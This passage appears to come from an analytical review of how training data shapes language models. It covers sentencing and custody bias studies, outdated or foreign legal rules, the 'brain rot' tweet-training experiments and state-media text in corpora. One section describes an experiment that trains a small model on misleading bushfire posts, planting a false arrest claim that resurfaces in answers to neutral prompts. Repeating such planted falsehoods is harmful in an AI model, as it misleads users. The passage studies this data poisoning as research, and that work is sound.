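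Some attributes describe the defendant, the victim or the crime, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and the time of the offence. Others concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial. The researchers changed the sentence that stated an attribute and left the rest of the case alone. They gave the model each version in a separate query so that it could not compare them. They also left out cases in which an attribute matters legally, such as a defendant's occupation when the charge is accepting bribes.

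For each model and attribute, they estimated

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ αⱼ Treatedⱼ + Σ βᵢ IDᵢ + ε

The sentence is measured in months. Treatedⱼ is 1 if the case has value j of the attribute, such as "female", and 0 otherwise. Each case has its own term βᵢ, so the regression compares a burglary only with other versions of the same burglary. If α for "female" were −0.10, the model would give women sentences about 10 percent shorter than those it gives men for the same facts.

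Each attribute needs one value as a reference, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 comparisons per model. At the 5 percent threshold, chance alone would make about five of them significant. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely chance was to produce at least k significant results among N comparisons, with threshold τ:

p = Σ (from l = k to N) C(N, l) τˡ (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ˡ

The study tested 16 models. The main analysis covers 15 of them at temperature 0, the setting that makes answers least random. Fourteen of the 15 had more significant biases than chance would explain. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is doubtful because they all use the same pool of cases. It also counts the attributes that mattered but doesn't measure how many months they added.

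The defendant's wealth affected the sentence in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Where the defendant's sex or household registration affected the sentence, women generally got shorter sentences and defendants with rural registration tended to get longer ones. Researchers had previously reported both patterns in human courts. Changing an attribute altered the sentence in more than 15 percent of cases on average, though some of those changes were random and favoured no group.

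Hu and colleagues also found that 14 of the 15 models were significantly less accurate for some groups than for others. Unequal accuracy is separate from bias. If the real sentence is 150 months for both sexes and a model gives men 100 and women 200, it is biased but equally wrong about both.

### Why the more accurate models were more biased

Models that gave sentences closer to those of real courts also showed more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns real judicial patterns also learns the inequalities in them. If they are right, the correlation is evidence that models inherit bias from courts.

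A statistical explanation is also possible. Suppose two models both add 5 percent to the sentences of poor defendants, but one gives steady answers while the other's answers vary randomly by 30 percent. The regression will easily detect the bias in the steady model but may miss it in the erratic one. The steady model will probably also be closer to the real sentences. Accuracy and the number of detected biases would then rise together, even though both models had learned the same prejudice. The other results fit this explanation well. More inconsistent models had fewer significant biases, and raising the temperature, which adds randomness, left fewer still.

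"More accurate" is also relative here, because none of these models reproduced Chinese sentencing closely. Their predictions were off by 65 months on average. The mean error was 219 percent of the real sentence, which means that many of the predicted sentences were far too long.

Some of the biases must have another source. Sexual orientation affected some models' sentencing, although Chinese judgments rarely record it. These models may have learned that association from ordinary web text or in post-training. Leniency towards women could have the same origin, since the stereotype that women are less dangerous is also common outside court records.

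The level of the court is a better candidate for inheritance, and it was among the attributes with the most bias. Higher courts handle more serious cases, so a model trained on judgments could learn to associate them with long sentences. Few people outside the legal system write about this pattern, and it doesn't require any judge to be prejudiced. The model would have learned an accurate statistic and then applied it to a case in which only the court level had changed.

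Model size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference to bias. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so the results may not hold for today's strongest systems.

### Classifiers trained on bail decisions and appeals

The training data of a commercial chatbot is too broad for researchers to trace a bias to court records. Two projects avoided this problem by training their own models on case outcomes.

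In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) used 10,000 Hindi-language cases from courts in Uttar Pradesh, where judges had granted bail in 36 percent of the cases. They reduced each case to five keywords and two categories of crime and trained a decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. Then they swapped Hindu and Muslim names among the keywords. A fair model would give the same probability of denial both times. This model's two probabilities differed by 0.237 on average, and the gap ranged from 0.054 for drug cases and 0.071 for murder to 0.38 for dowry cases and 0.48 for theft.

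The direction of the effect varied by crime. In 9 of 11 murder cases where the model had denied bail, Hindu names reversed the decision more often than Muslim names did. But in three dowry cases where the model had granted bail, Hindu names led it to deny bail more often than Muslim names did. These are raw counts, so they are comparable only if the researchers tried the same number of names from each group.

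Girhepuje and colleagues warn that their results do not indicate bias in the Indian courts. Most people in Uttar Pradesh are Hindu, so the model had fewer cases with Muslim names to learn from and may have learned accidental patterns from them. The experiment shows that court records can produce a biased model even if the judges were fair, but the model it used was a decision tree with seven features, which is very different from a language model.

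Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, used a language model and 85,274 cases in German, French and Italian. They translated 70 terms that experts consider undesirable ways to refer to people, and checked whether these words occurred unusually often in cases that the court dismissed or approved. The French word "victime" (victim) appeared 3,928 times in the training data, and 3,132 of those appearances were in dismissed cases, compared with the 2,993 that the overall dismissal rate would predict. "Hausfrau" (housewife) appeared unusually often in approved cases, which accounted for 44 percent of its appearances, compared with an overall approval rate of 24 percent.

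The researchers then trained a legal language model to predict the outcomes. The French and German words for "victim" consistently pushed it towards predicting dismissal, even in cases that the court had approved. Wehnert and colleagues describe this as an artefact of legal language rather than a social bias, because "victim" is a neutral term in a judgment. Several of the words linked to approval refer to disability, so some of the pattern may reflect which kinds of appeal succeed. The result still shows how a model can base its predictions on a pattern in court records that is not a reason for the court's decision.

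Both projects trained their models on cases labeled with their outcomes, whereas a chatbot mostly learns about law during pretraining, by predicting the words of opinions. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) found in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* that changing the pretrained model had little effect on a classifier's bias, but slight changes in which words occurred together in the task-specific training data had a significant effect. The Indian and Swiss results therefore apply most directly to prediction tools trained on past decisions.

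### Parenting time in a Czech divorce

People without a lawyer are more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four such chatbots a realistic Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. One parent always had one of nine problems, such as depression, drug use, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children to Prague without consent. The researchers ran every combination 20 times per model and got 2,494 usable answers from 2,880 attempts.

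The table gives the average percentage of parenting time for the parent with the problem. Each gap is the second parent's percentage minus the first's.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Gap with names | Gap with neutral labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 2.8 |
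| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam. For Llama, the gap was the same without names, so it must come from other details of the story. Eve and Parent2 had both taken parental leave and earned less. Llama might have inferred from these details that Parent2 was the mother, or it might have counted them in that parent's favour regardless of gender.

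Claude's large gap comes mainly from a few problems and looks suspicious. Adam got 27 percent of the parenting time when he was violent towards Eve, but Eve got 68 percent when she was violent towards him. Parent2 got 30 percent for the same conduct. If Claude sometimes reported the other parent's share by mistake, Eve's real figure would be about 32 percent and most of the difference would disappear. The published averages can't rule this out. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance.

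The direction of the bias does match Czech practice. The law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but mothers received sole custody in 64.5 percent of cases in 2024, down from 86.6 percent in 2012. The direction also matches a belief about mothers that is common in many countries and kinds of text, and Czech judgments are probably a tiny part of these models' training data. The test is therefore better evidence of a bias in some models than of where the bias came from.

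One small study suggests that models do not always reproduce the gender balance of the legal texts they are given. In *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, Deroy and Maity (2023) had models summarise UK Supreme Court judgments containing 94,407 male-related words and 53,826 female-related ones. Experts' summaries retained 9.1 percent of each. In one version of the task, GPT-3.5 Turbo retained 5.2 percent of the male-related words and 6.3 percent of the female-related ones, slightly reducing the imbalance. The study tested text in a prompt, so it provides little evidence about text learned in training.

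### Overruled, outdated and foreign law

Errors of law are easier to check than bias because a lawyer can look up the rule. Much of the evidence concerns fabrications, such as citations of cases that never existed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites tests in which general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58 percent of the time, and commercial legal research tools with retrieval did so on 17 to 33 percent of queries. The rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

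These totals don't measure how often a model repeats an outdated legal rule. For example, from 1984 to 2024 US courts followed *Chevron*, a Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled it in June 2024. Forty years of opinions describe *Chevron* as binding in consistent, formal language, and a model is likely to learn claims stated that way.

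Those opinions were all correct about *Chevron* when judges wrote them. A model passes on an error only when it presents their account of it as current law. Because opinions carry dates, a model can learn which rule belongs to which period, provided its training data includes enough text from after the change.

Statutes create the same problem with less warning, since a legislature can replace a rule on a fixed day. Until the end of 2025, Czech law distinguished between care by one parent, alternating care and joint care. Since January 1, 2026, judges have instead set how the child's time is divided between the parents. A model trained only on earlier text may present the old categories as current law unless it looks up the statute.

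A model may also give a rule that is correct, but for the wrong country. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, while in England the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs. Open legal corpora in English are mostly American, so a model may give an English tenant the American rule if the question does not mention England. Repeating the question with the country named would help to find the cause. If the second answer is right, the model has learned both rules and had defaulted to the more common one. If it is still wrong, the corpus may contain too little English law.

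When a model misstates a legal rule, researchers can sometimes trace the error to its source, as they did when they matched GPT-4's kidney adjustment to an equation from 2009. An outdated or foreign rule should match a real law from a specific time and place, while an invented rule will usually match none. Researchers could also ask the model for the rule as it stood on several dates, or compare models whose training text ends before and after a change in the law.

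### An experiment that could settle the question

For judicial bias, some of the four links in the causal chain are better supported than others. Open corpora certainly contain discriminatory precedents and unequal word associations, although outsiders can't check the corpora of commercial models. The "Jane Doe" test is modest evidence that models learn courts' habits. Finished chatbots show bias in legal decisions, so some bias survives post-training. The evidence is weakest for the effect, because nobody has shown that these chatbots would be less biased if they had not been trained on court opinions.

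Testing whether models inherit courts' biases from legal texts would require training the same model with and without those texts, and no such experiment seems to have been published. A related study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removed sources from the Pile one at a time and measured performance on 27 question-answering tasks. Removing the general web crawl hurt performance on academic questions much more than removing the academic sources did. Deleting a collection of court opinions might likewise change little if web pages repeat their content.

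*Pythia* (2023) repeated part of a model's pretraining with different pronoun frequencies, keeping everything else the same, and then measured gender bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed all toxic sentences, 3.39 percent of a small corpus, which significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. As a control, it removed equally many harmless sentences. This harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the loss of text alone could not explain the drop in bias.

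A test for judicial bias could combine these methods by pretraining three versions of a model:

| Version | Legal part of the corpus |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Court opinions as published |
| Swapped | The same opinions, with names and gendered words exchanged at random between cases |
| Replaced | The same amount of formal text on other subjects |

Researchers would have to make the swaps consistently within each case and skip any case in which sex or ethnicity matters legally. The swaps would break the link between groups and outcomes but keep the law intact. Researchers would then give all three versions the same post-training, repeat the process with several random seeds, and run a test like JudiFair.

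If the swapped version were as accurate as the original but less biased, the associations in the opinions would be a cause. If the two were equally biased, the source would more likely be the rest of the corpus or post-training. The replaced version would show what the model learns from legal text as a whole, but it could not establish the source of the bias by itself, because a model that knows less law might sentence defendants less consistently. The regression would then find fewer significant biases even if the underlying prejudice were just as strong.

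## What does engagement-optimised social media content do to a model?

Social media platforms use software to decide how many people see a post, mostly by predicting how they will react. A model trained on posts promoted this way could learn particular falsehoods from them, or it could pick up a style that is short, angry and light on reasons. Researchers have tested these two possibilities in separate experiments.

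### How a feed selects posts

Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, and each of them reads a few hundred at most. The platform's software removes clearly illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts for each user and ranks them. To rank a post, it estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways and adds up the estimates:

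score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using ten kinds of response, including lingering on a tweet for two minutes. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*.

Suppose a ranking formula gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. A pleasant post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. A provocative post with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58. The provocative post ranks higher even though it is less than half as likely to get a like. Like the loss function in pretraining, the formula has no term for truth.

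*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured what Twitter's ranking favoured. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, then asked the person about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets for the same person holds constant whom that person follows.

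The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, according to the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and expressed more sadness and anxiety. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, and did not report preferring the political tweets that the ranking had chosen. The results were in the same direction when GPT-4, rather than the readers, rated the tweets.

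Replies may explain part of this. Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in late 2024 and found that people followed accounts whose posts matched their own values (an average correlation of 0.30), while the ranking promoted posts that tended not to (−0.15). People's likes and reposts also matched their values, but their replies did so less, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative. The researchers suggest that users argue with posts they dislike, and that the algorithm then shows them more of these posts. They have not tested this causally, and their data on personal engagement comes from only 149 people.

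Both studies measure what users see, which differs from what a training corpus contains. A crawler that copies every public post also collects the ones nobody read, so ranking affects the corpus only indirectly. Widely seen posts attract replies and quotations, which the crawler also copies, and people who want an audience may learn to write in the style that gets one. Ranking matters much more if a developer selects posts or pages by popularity.

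### Routes into a training corpus

Developers can collect public posts from the open web, buy them from a platform or, if they own a platform, use its posts directly. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of social and user-generated text at 17.24 percent in the Pile, the public corpus used in several earlier experiments.

That figure is the combined weight of five parts of the Pile: Stack Exchange questions and answers, Hacker News discussions, Ubuntu support chats, YouTube subtitles, and web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. The linked pages make up more than half of the total, and most of them are ordinary articles rather than posts. The Pile has no collection of tweets, although tweets can enter a general corpus through news stories and blogs that quote them.

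In 2024, Reddit signed licensing agreements giving Google and OpenAI access to its posts. A licensed feed can include votes and the structure of each discussion, which a developer could use to favour or discard popular comments. Developers can also convert forum text into other forms, such as the question-and-answer items derived from Reddit in Olmo 3's midtraining.

Companies that own social media platforms can train on their users' posts without licensing them from another company. Meta has trained its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. X's terms allow it to train its chatbot, Grok, on public posts, while its rules for outside developers have prohibited them from training large models on X content since 2025. Grok's training data may therefore contain far more X posts than its competitors' data. Outsiders can't work out how much of this content the models were trained on, because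 neither Meta nor X publishes the posts' share of the training mix.

Developers have also used engagement to choose which web pages enter a corpus. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes, treating the votes as a sign that people had found a page interesting, educational or funny. An enlarged version of this collection supplied 22 percent of the training mixture for GPT-3. Developers now rely more on trained quality classifiers, but Reddit votes can still affect which pages are selected. The classifier behind DataComp-LM, an open corpus from 2024, was trained partly on highly rated answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

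OpenAI used Reddit votes to select web pages for GPT-2's training data, which is different from ranking a feed by engagement. People who vote for a link may have read the article, and a threshold of three votes lets through pages that never spread widely. So this selection does not mean GPT-2 learned from the kind of angry posts that Milli and colleagues found at the top of Twitter feeds.

### The "brain rot" experiments

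"Brain rot", Oxford University Press's word of the year for 2024, refers to the supposed effect on people of consuming large amounts of trivial online content. In a paper revised in October 2026, Xing and colleagues asked whether training on such content has a comparable effect on language models. They measured test scores, so the term is a metaphor when applied to models.

The researchers used four finished chat models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 0.5 billion, and Qwen3 with 4 billion. The training text came from a million public tweets, which they sorted in two ways.

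Under the researchers' main definition, a junk tweet has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while a control tweet has more than 100 tokens and a total of 500 or fewer. The available control tweets came to 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers sampled the same amount of junk.

The second definition is based on content. GPT-4o-mini labelled a tweet as junk if it contained, for instance, a conspiracy theory, an unsupported claim, clickbait or boasting about a perfect holiday. It labelled accurate and thoughtful tweets as high quality. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76 percent of the time. These two sets also contained 1.22 million tokens each.

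Each model went through continual pretraining on one set, with three passes over the text, and then a short round of post-training on 5,000 example answers. Matched controls received the same treatment with control tweets. The researchers also mixed junk and control tweets in different proportions. These are the results for Llama under the popularity-and-length definition:

| Share of junk | Science questions, with reasoning | Long-context tests, overall | Finding common words |
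| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 91.8 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 83.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 62.7 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 52.3 |

The science questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school questions, and the model had to reason step by step before answering. In the long-context tests, it had to find or combine information in texts of about 4,000 tokens. The score for finding common words, one of the 13 long-context tasks, fell unusually far, from 83.7 to 52.3.

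Replacing a fifth of the control tweets with junk barely changed any of these scores. When junk was defined by content, even 80 percent junk did little harm, and the reasoning score fell from 76.6 to 67.7 only when all the text was junk. A modest amount of better text may therefore protect a model from most of the damage, at least at this scale.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the overall trend because the revised paper's results are inconsistent. Its abstract and main results table still contain the older control scores of 74.9 for reasoning and 84.4 for finding common words. In places, the main and full results tables differ much more. On a variable-tracking task, Llama's score after training on half junk data is 94.1 in the main table and 59.4 in the full one.

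### Which models changed, and how

Llama was the most sensitive of the four models overall, although the smallest model lost slightly more on the long-context tests. The next table compares control and junk tweets under the popularity-and-length definition. Its last column gives the psychopathy score from TRAIT, a test in which the model chooses responses to everyday situations.

| Model | Reasoning, control / junk | Long context, control / junk | Psychopathy, original / control / junk |
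| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 72.1 / 57.2 | 89.7 / 71.0 | 2.2 / 39.7 / 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.0 / 83.5 | 92.9 / 88.6 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 38.1 / 31.4 | 67.8 / 47.6 | 9.5 / 4.4 / 12.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 / 86.4 | 94.1 / 93.3 | 21.5 / 0.8 / 2.1 |

All four models reasoned worse after training on junk tweets than on control tweets. One lost 15 points and the other three lost 4 to 7. Xing and colleagues summarise results across models with Hedges' g, which divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the models' scores and adjusts for the small sample. The average fall in reasoning scores is 7.5 points and the standard deviation is about 25, so g is roughly 0.3 before the adjustment, which is conventionally a small effect. But g may understate a consistent change, because most of the spread comes from differences between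 the models that existed before the tweet training.

The personality results, which attracted attention, are the weakest part of the study. Training on the long, unpopular control tweets raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, while Qwen3's score fell sharply after training on either kind of tweet. These large shifts in opposite directions probably reflect how further training changes a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, as well as any effect specific to junk. When junk was defined by content, Llama scored higher on psychopathy after training on junk than after training on the control tweets, but lower on narcissism and Machiavellianism.

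The reasoning results are easier to interpret. After junk training, Llama got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong. GPT-4o-mini classified the errors and found no reasoning before the answer in 74.8 percent of them. When the researchers asked the same questions without requesting step-by-step reasoning, junk training lowered the score by only 4.6 points, from 46.2 to 41.6. So most of the harm seems to come from the model not writing out its steps. A model that has just been trained on very short posts could easily pick up this habit without losing the relevant scientific knowledge.

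Prompting Llama to criticise and revise its own answers did not help, but giving it criticism from GPT-4o-mini did. After six rounds, Llama was about as unlikely to skip its reasoning as the original model. But the criticism also pointed out specific errors of fact and logic, so the stronger model may have supplied some of the answers.

Further training only partly restored the model. The researchers tried up to 50,000 example answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best results were still 17.3 points below the original model on reasoning and 9 points below it on long-context tests. Junk explains only part of that gap, since the control model also scored 5.1 and 4.2 points below the original. The amount of repair training was also tiny by industry standards, and the example answers came from Alpaca,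 a dataset of mostly brief replies that is poorly suited to restoring long reasoning.

### Popularity, length or just tweets?

Because the junk tweets were short and the control tweets long, the main comparison can't separate the effect of popularity from that of length. Xing and colleagues therefore varied each separately. Training on short tweets lowered the reasoning score by 10.0 points compared with long ones, whatever their popularity. Training on tweets with more than 500 reactions lowered it by 16.6 points compared with tweets that had none, whatever their length. Length mattered slightly more on long-context tests, where short tweets lowered the score by 16.9 points and popular tweets by 13.7.

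Likes measure readers' reactions and are not part of a tweet's text, so popularity can affect the model only through features of the text that popular tweets share. In samples of 5,000 tweets, the junk contained more anger, insults and negative sentiment than the control text, and used "I" and "me" more often. That fits what Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's feed. The control tweets contained more duplicates, so repetition does not explain the junk's effect. Xing and colleagues call the differences in emotion and self-reference potential mediators, since they did not vary anger or self-reference separately. Popular tweets may also differ in subject or in who writes them.

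The control tweets are also unusual. Only 1.3 percent of tweets in the collection exceeded 100 tokens. The paper dates the collection to 2010, but this is probably wrong, because tweets were then limited to 140 characters, or about 35 tokens of ordinary English. Even under the later limit of 280 characters, plain prose rarely reaches 100 tokens. Many control tweets must therefore consist largely of links, usernames or hashtags, and are unlikely to be careful long-form writing.

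The revised paper adds two comparisons, one using randomly chosen tweets and the other using C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Both had the same number of tokens as the junk. The last row gives a risk score based on harmful requests, where higher is worse.

| Llama 3 test | Original | Web pages | Control tweets | Random tweets | Junk tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
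| Long context | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Harmful requests | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on random tweets lowered reasoning scores no more than training on clean web pages did. Junk tweets lowered scores by a further 9 to 10 points, which is the best evidence in the study that viral text has an effect of its own. On long-context tests, however, random tweets account for 13.3 points of the 18.7-point gap between control and junk. That 13.3-point loss probably has more to do with short text than with viral text, because about half of all tweets in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, while fewer than 3 percent have more than 500 reactions.

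The outcome also depends on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. Cutting it to one-tenth of its original value shrank the long-context gap between the control and junk models from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the original value, even the control model's score dropped sharply, to 40.3, and the junk model's fell to 11.6.

A larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, also got worse, dropping from 57.8 to 52.7 on the science questions without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers report no control run for this model, so some of the drop could come from further training on any text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training on control tweets alone lowered the score on that test by 1.3 points.

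The paper now calls itself a pilot study, and the heading of its main results describes junk and lower scores as "associated", though the abstract still calls data quality a causal driver. Both descriptions are defensible. The researchers chose the training text and held the procedure constant, so the text did cause the difference between their models. But they have not established which property of the text was responsible, or whether the same thing happens in a full training run. Their 1.22 million tokens would be about 0.00002 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text, where the tweets would be mixed with articles, books and code. The results are more relevant to a company that regularly updates a finished model on fresh posts.

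An anonymous version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* went to reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. No independent replication or detailed published critique seems to have appeared, so the extra controls in the revised paper are still the most demanding test of its claims.

More fundamentally, the study didn't test whether models learned false claims from the tweets. It tested their abilities, compliance with harmful requests and responses to personality questionnaires. It also can't isolate the effect of misinformation, because its content definition grouped conspiracy theories with boasts about holidays.

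### What bushfire posts taught a model

Tian and Rizoiu, who created the Guess the Capital game, tested beliefs directly with real Facebook posts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales announced that 183 people had faced legal action over fire-related offences since November. That number included people who had received only a caution. Police had charged 24 people with lighting fires deliberately. Facebook users misreported the total as more than 180 arrests for arson.

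*Misinformation Without Triggers* trained a small Qwen model on engagement-optimised posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. (The appendix says the model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, but the main text calls it Qwen3.5.) Each version was trained on 256,000 tokens, and 100 misleading passages made up 1.76 percent of the first version's tokens. All three versions were also trained on accurate statements about the 183 people facing legal action, so the number alone would not show which text a model had learned from.

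The researchers then gave each model twelve prompts that asked for things like a summary of the fires or a short news briefing. None of the prompts contained the false claim. With three training seeds per version, this produced 36 answers each:

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
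| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 false assertions came in response to the ten prompts that mentioned neither arson nor deliberate lighting. Requests for a briefing produced the story most often, in seven of nine answers. The effect varied between seeds, from 2 to 8 of 12 answers, but neither control exceeded 1 of 12 with any seed.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number as 183. One reported that police had arrested 13 people for arson, and others gave 18 or 133. Someone searching the answers for "183" would miss more than half of the false accounts. Correcting the posts only partly fixed the problem (right-hand column). Models trained on corrected posts usually described the legal situation properly but often changed the number of people charged, for example to 14.

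These results show that a falsehood from social media can resurface in answers to open questions. The researchers didn't compare posts by engagement, so the results are not evidence that popular posts are more harmful than ignored ones. The experiment also covers only one story and one small model, and the false passages were far more concentrated than they would be in a general corpus.

### Separating the number from the wording

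The Facebook posts contained two errors: a number that was too high and a false description of what police had done. To find out which one taught the models the arson story, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either number, 24 or 183, with either wording, "charged over alleged deliberately lit fires" or "arrests for arson". They trained three models on each combination and three on neutral text, and asked each model four questions:

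| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | Charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Neutral text | Neutral text | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The arrest wording produced the arrest claim whichever number came with it. The inflated number spread separately and never produced the claim by itself. Each row contains only 12 answers, but the effect appeared with every seed. It also appeared in answers to the twelve earlier prompts, where the arrest wording led to 14 and 16 false assertions out of 36 and the charges wording led to none.

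The false wording also displaced the accurate description in the models' answers. Models trained on the charges wording mentioned charges over deliberately lit fires in at least half of their answers, while models trained on the arrest wording never did. Even when models were trained on the correct number and wording, only one of their 12 answers gave the number, the charges, the time and place, and the fact that the allegations were still unproven.

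In the original Facebook experiment, the models gave the false figure of 183 less often as training went on. The researchers asked at two points in training how many people had been charged, and compared each answer with thresholds of 50 and 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Between the two points, answers of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, mostly because the models switched to 133. Since 133 is also above both thresholds, the switch did not reduce the number of wrong decisions, which rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

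Some of that rise was not caused by the posts, since models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and their wrong decisions increased from 55 to 68. Models trained on the misleading posts still ended with a higher error rate than those trained on neutral text. Models trained on the corrected posts made the fewest errors, 48 out of 96, but none of the final models gave the true figure of 24.

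## Does government control of the media reach models through their training data?

A government that controls the press can order newspapers to print its wording and stop them from printing anything else, whereas Facebook users chose to repeat the story about arson arrests. Web pages from such a country will contain many consistent copies of the official account and few replies to it. The experiments on coherent errors suggest that a model should learn that account easily. Training doesn't penalize the model for failing to predict the articles that censors blocked, because those articles aren't in the data.

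Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six studies, published together in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. Five concern China and one compares 37 other countries. No single study covers all four links of the causal chain (presence, learning, effect and survival), so the conclusion depends on how well the studies fit together.

The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a government scripts or curates. They had two Chinese collections of it. One holds 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that party and commercial newspapers printed as their own, but that a statistical method traced to government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

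### Official phrases in open and closed corpora

To test whether government-controlled media appears in training data, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl with about 189 million Chinese documents. They split every document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored pairs of documents by how many sequences they shared, from 0 for none to 1 for all. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one research assistant saw signs of copying in 85.6 percent and another in 94.8 percent.

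About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at roughly that rate. For documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword.

Most of the matching pages share only some passages with a state article. Only 12 percent of the matching pages come from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches include those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked official websites would therefore fail to filter out most of this text.

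Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a training corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio overstates the difference, because the researchers identified state text by its wording, wherever it appeared, but counted Wikipedia only by web address, which misses copies on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's text by wording too, the ratio was about 12.

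OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested five of the companies' models by having them complete phrases. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated news from the rest of CulturaX, and another 1,000 typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation differed from the real ending by less than 40 percent, measured in character edits.

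The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the general ones. The state phrases were not easier to guess. In a sample of CulturaX, 44 percent of the general openings had only one continuation, compared with 6 percent of the state openings. (Many of the general phrases are boilerplate, such as the notice that an article represents only its author's views.)

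Many of the state phrases are political formulas, like the one about being guided by Xi Jinping Thought, that also appear in speeches and local government notices. A model that completes one may therefore never have seen the news article. To address this, the researchers also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripted articles, and the models could reproduce some of those too. This is good evidence that the models learned from the scripted articles, but it doesn't yet show how they answer questions.

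### Training Llama on scripted news

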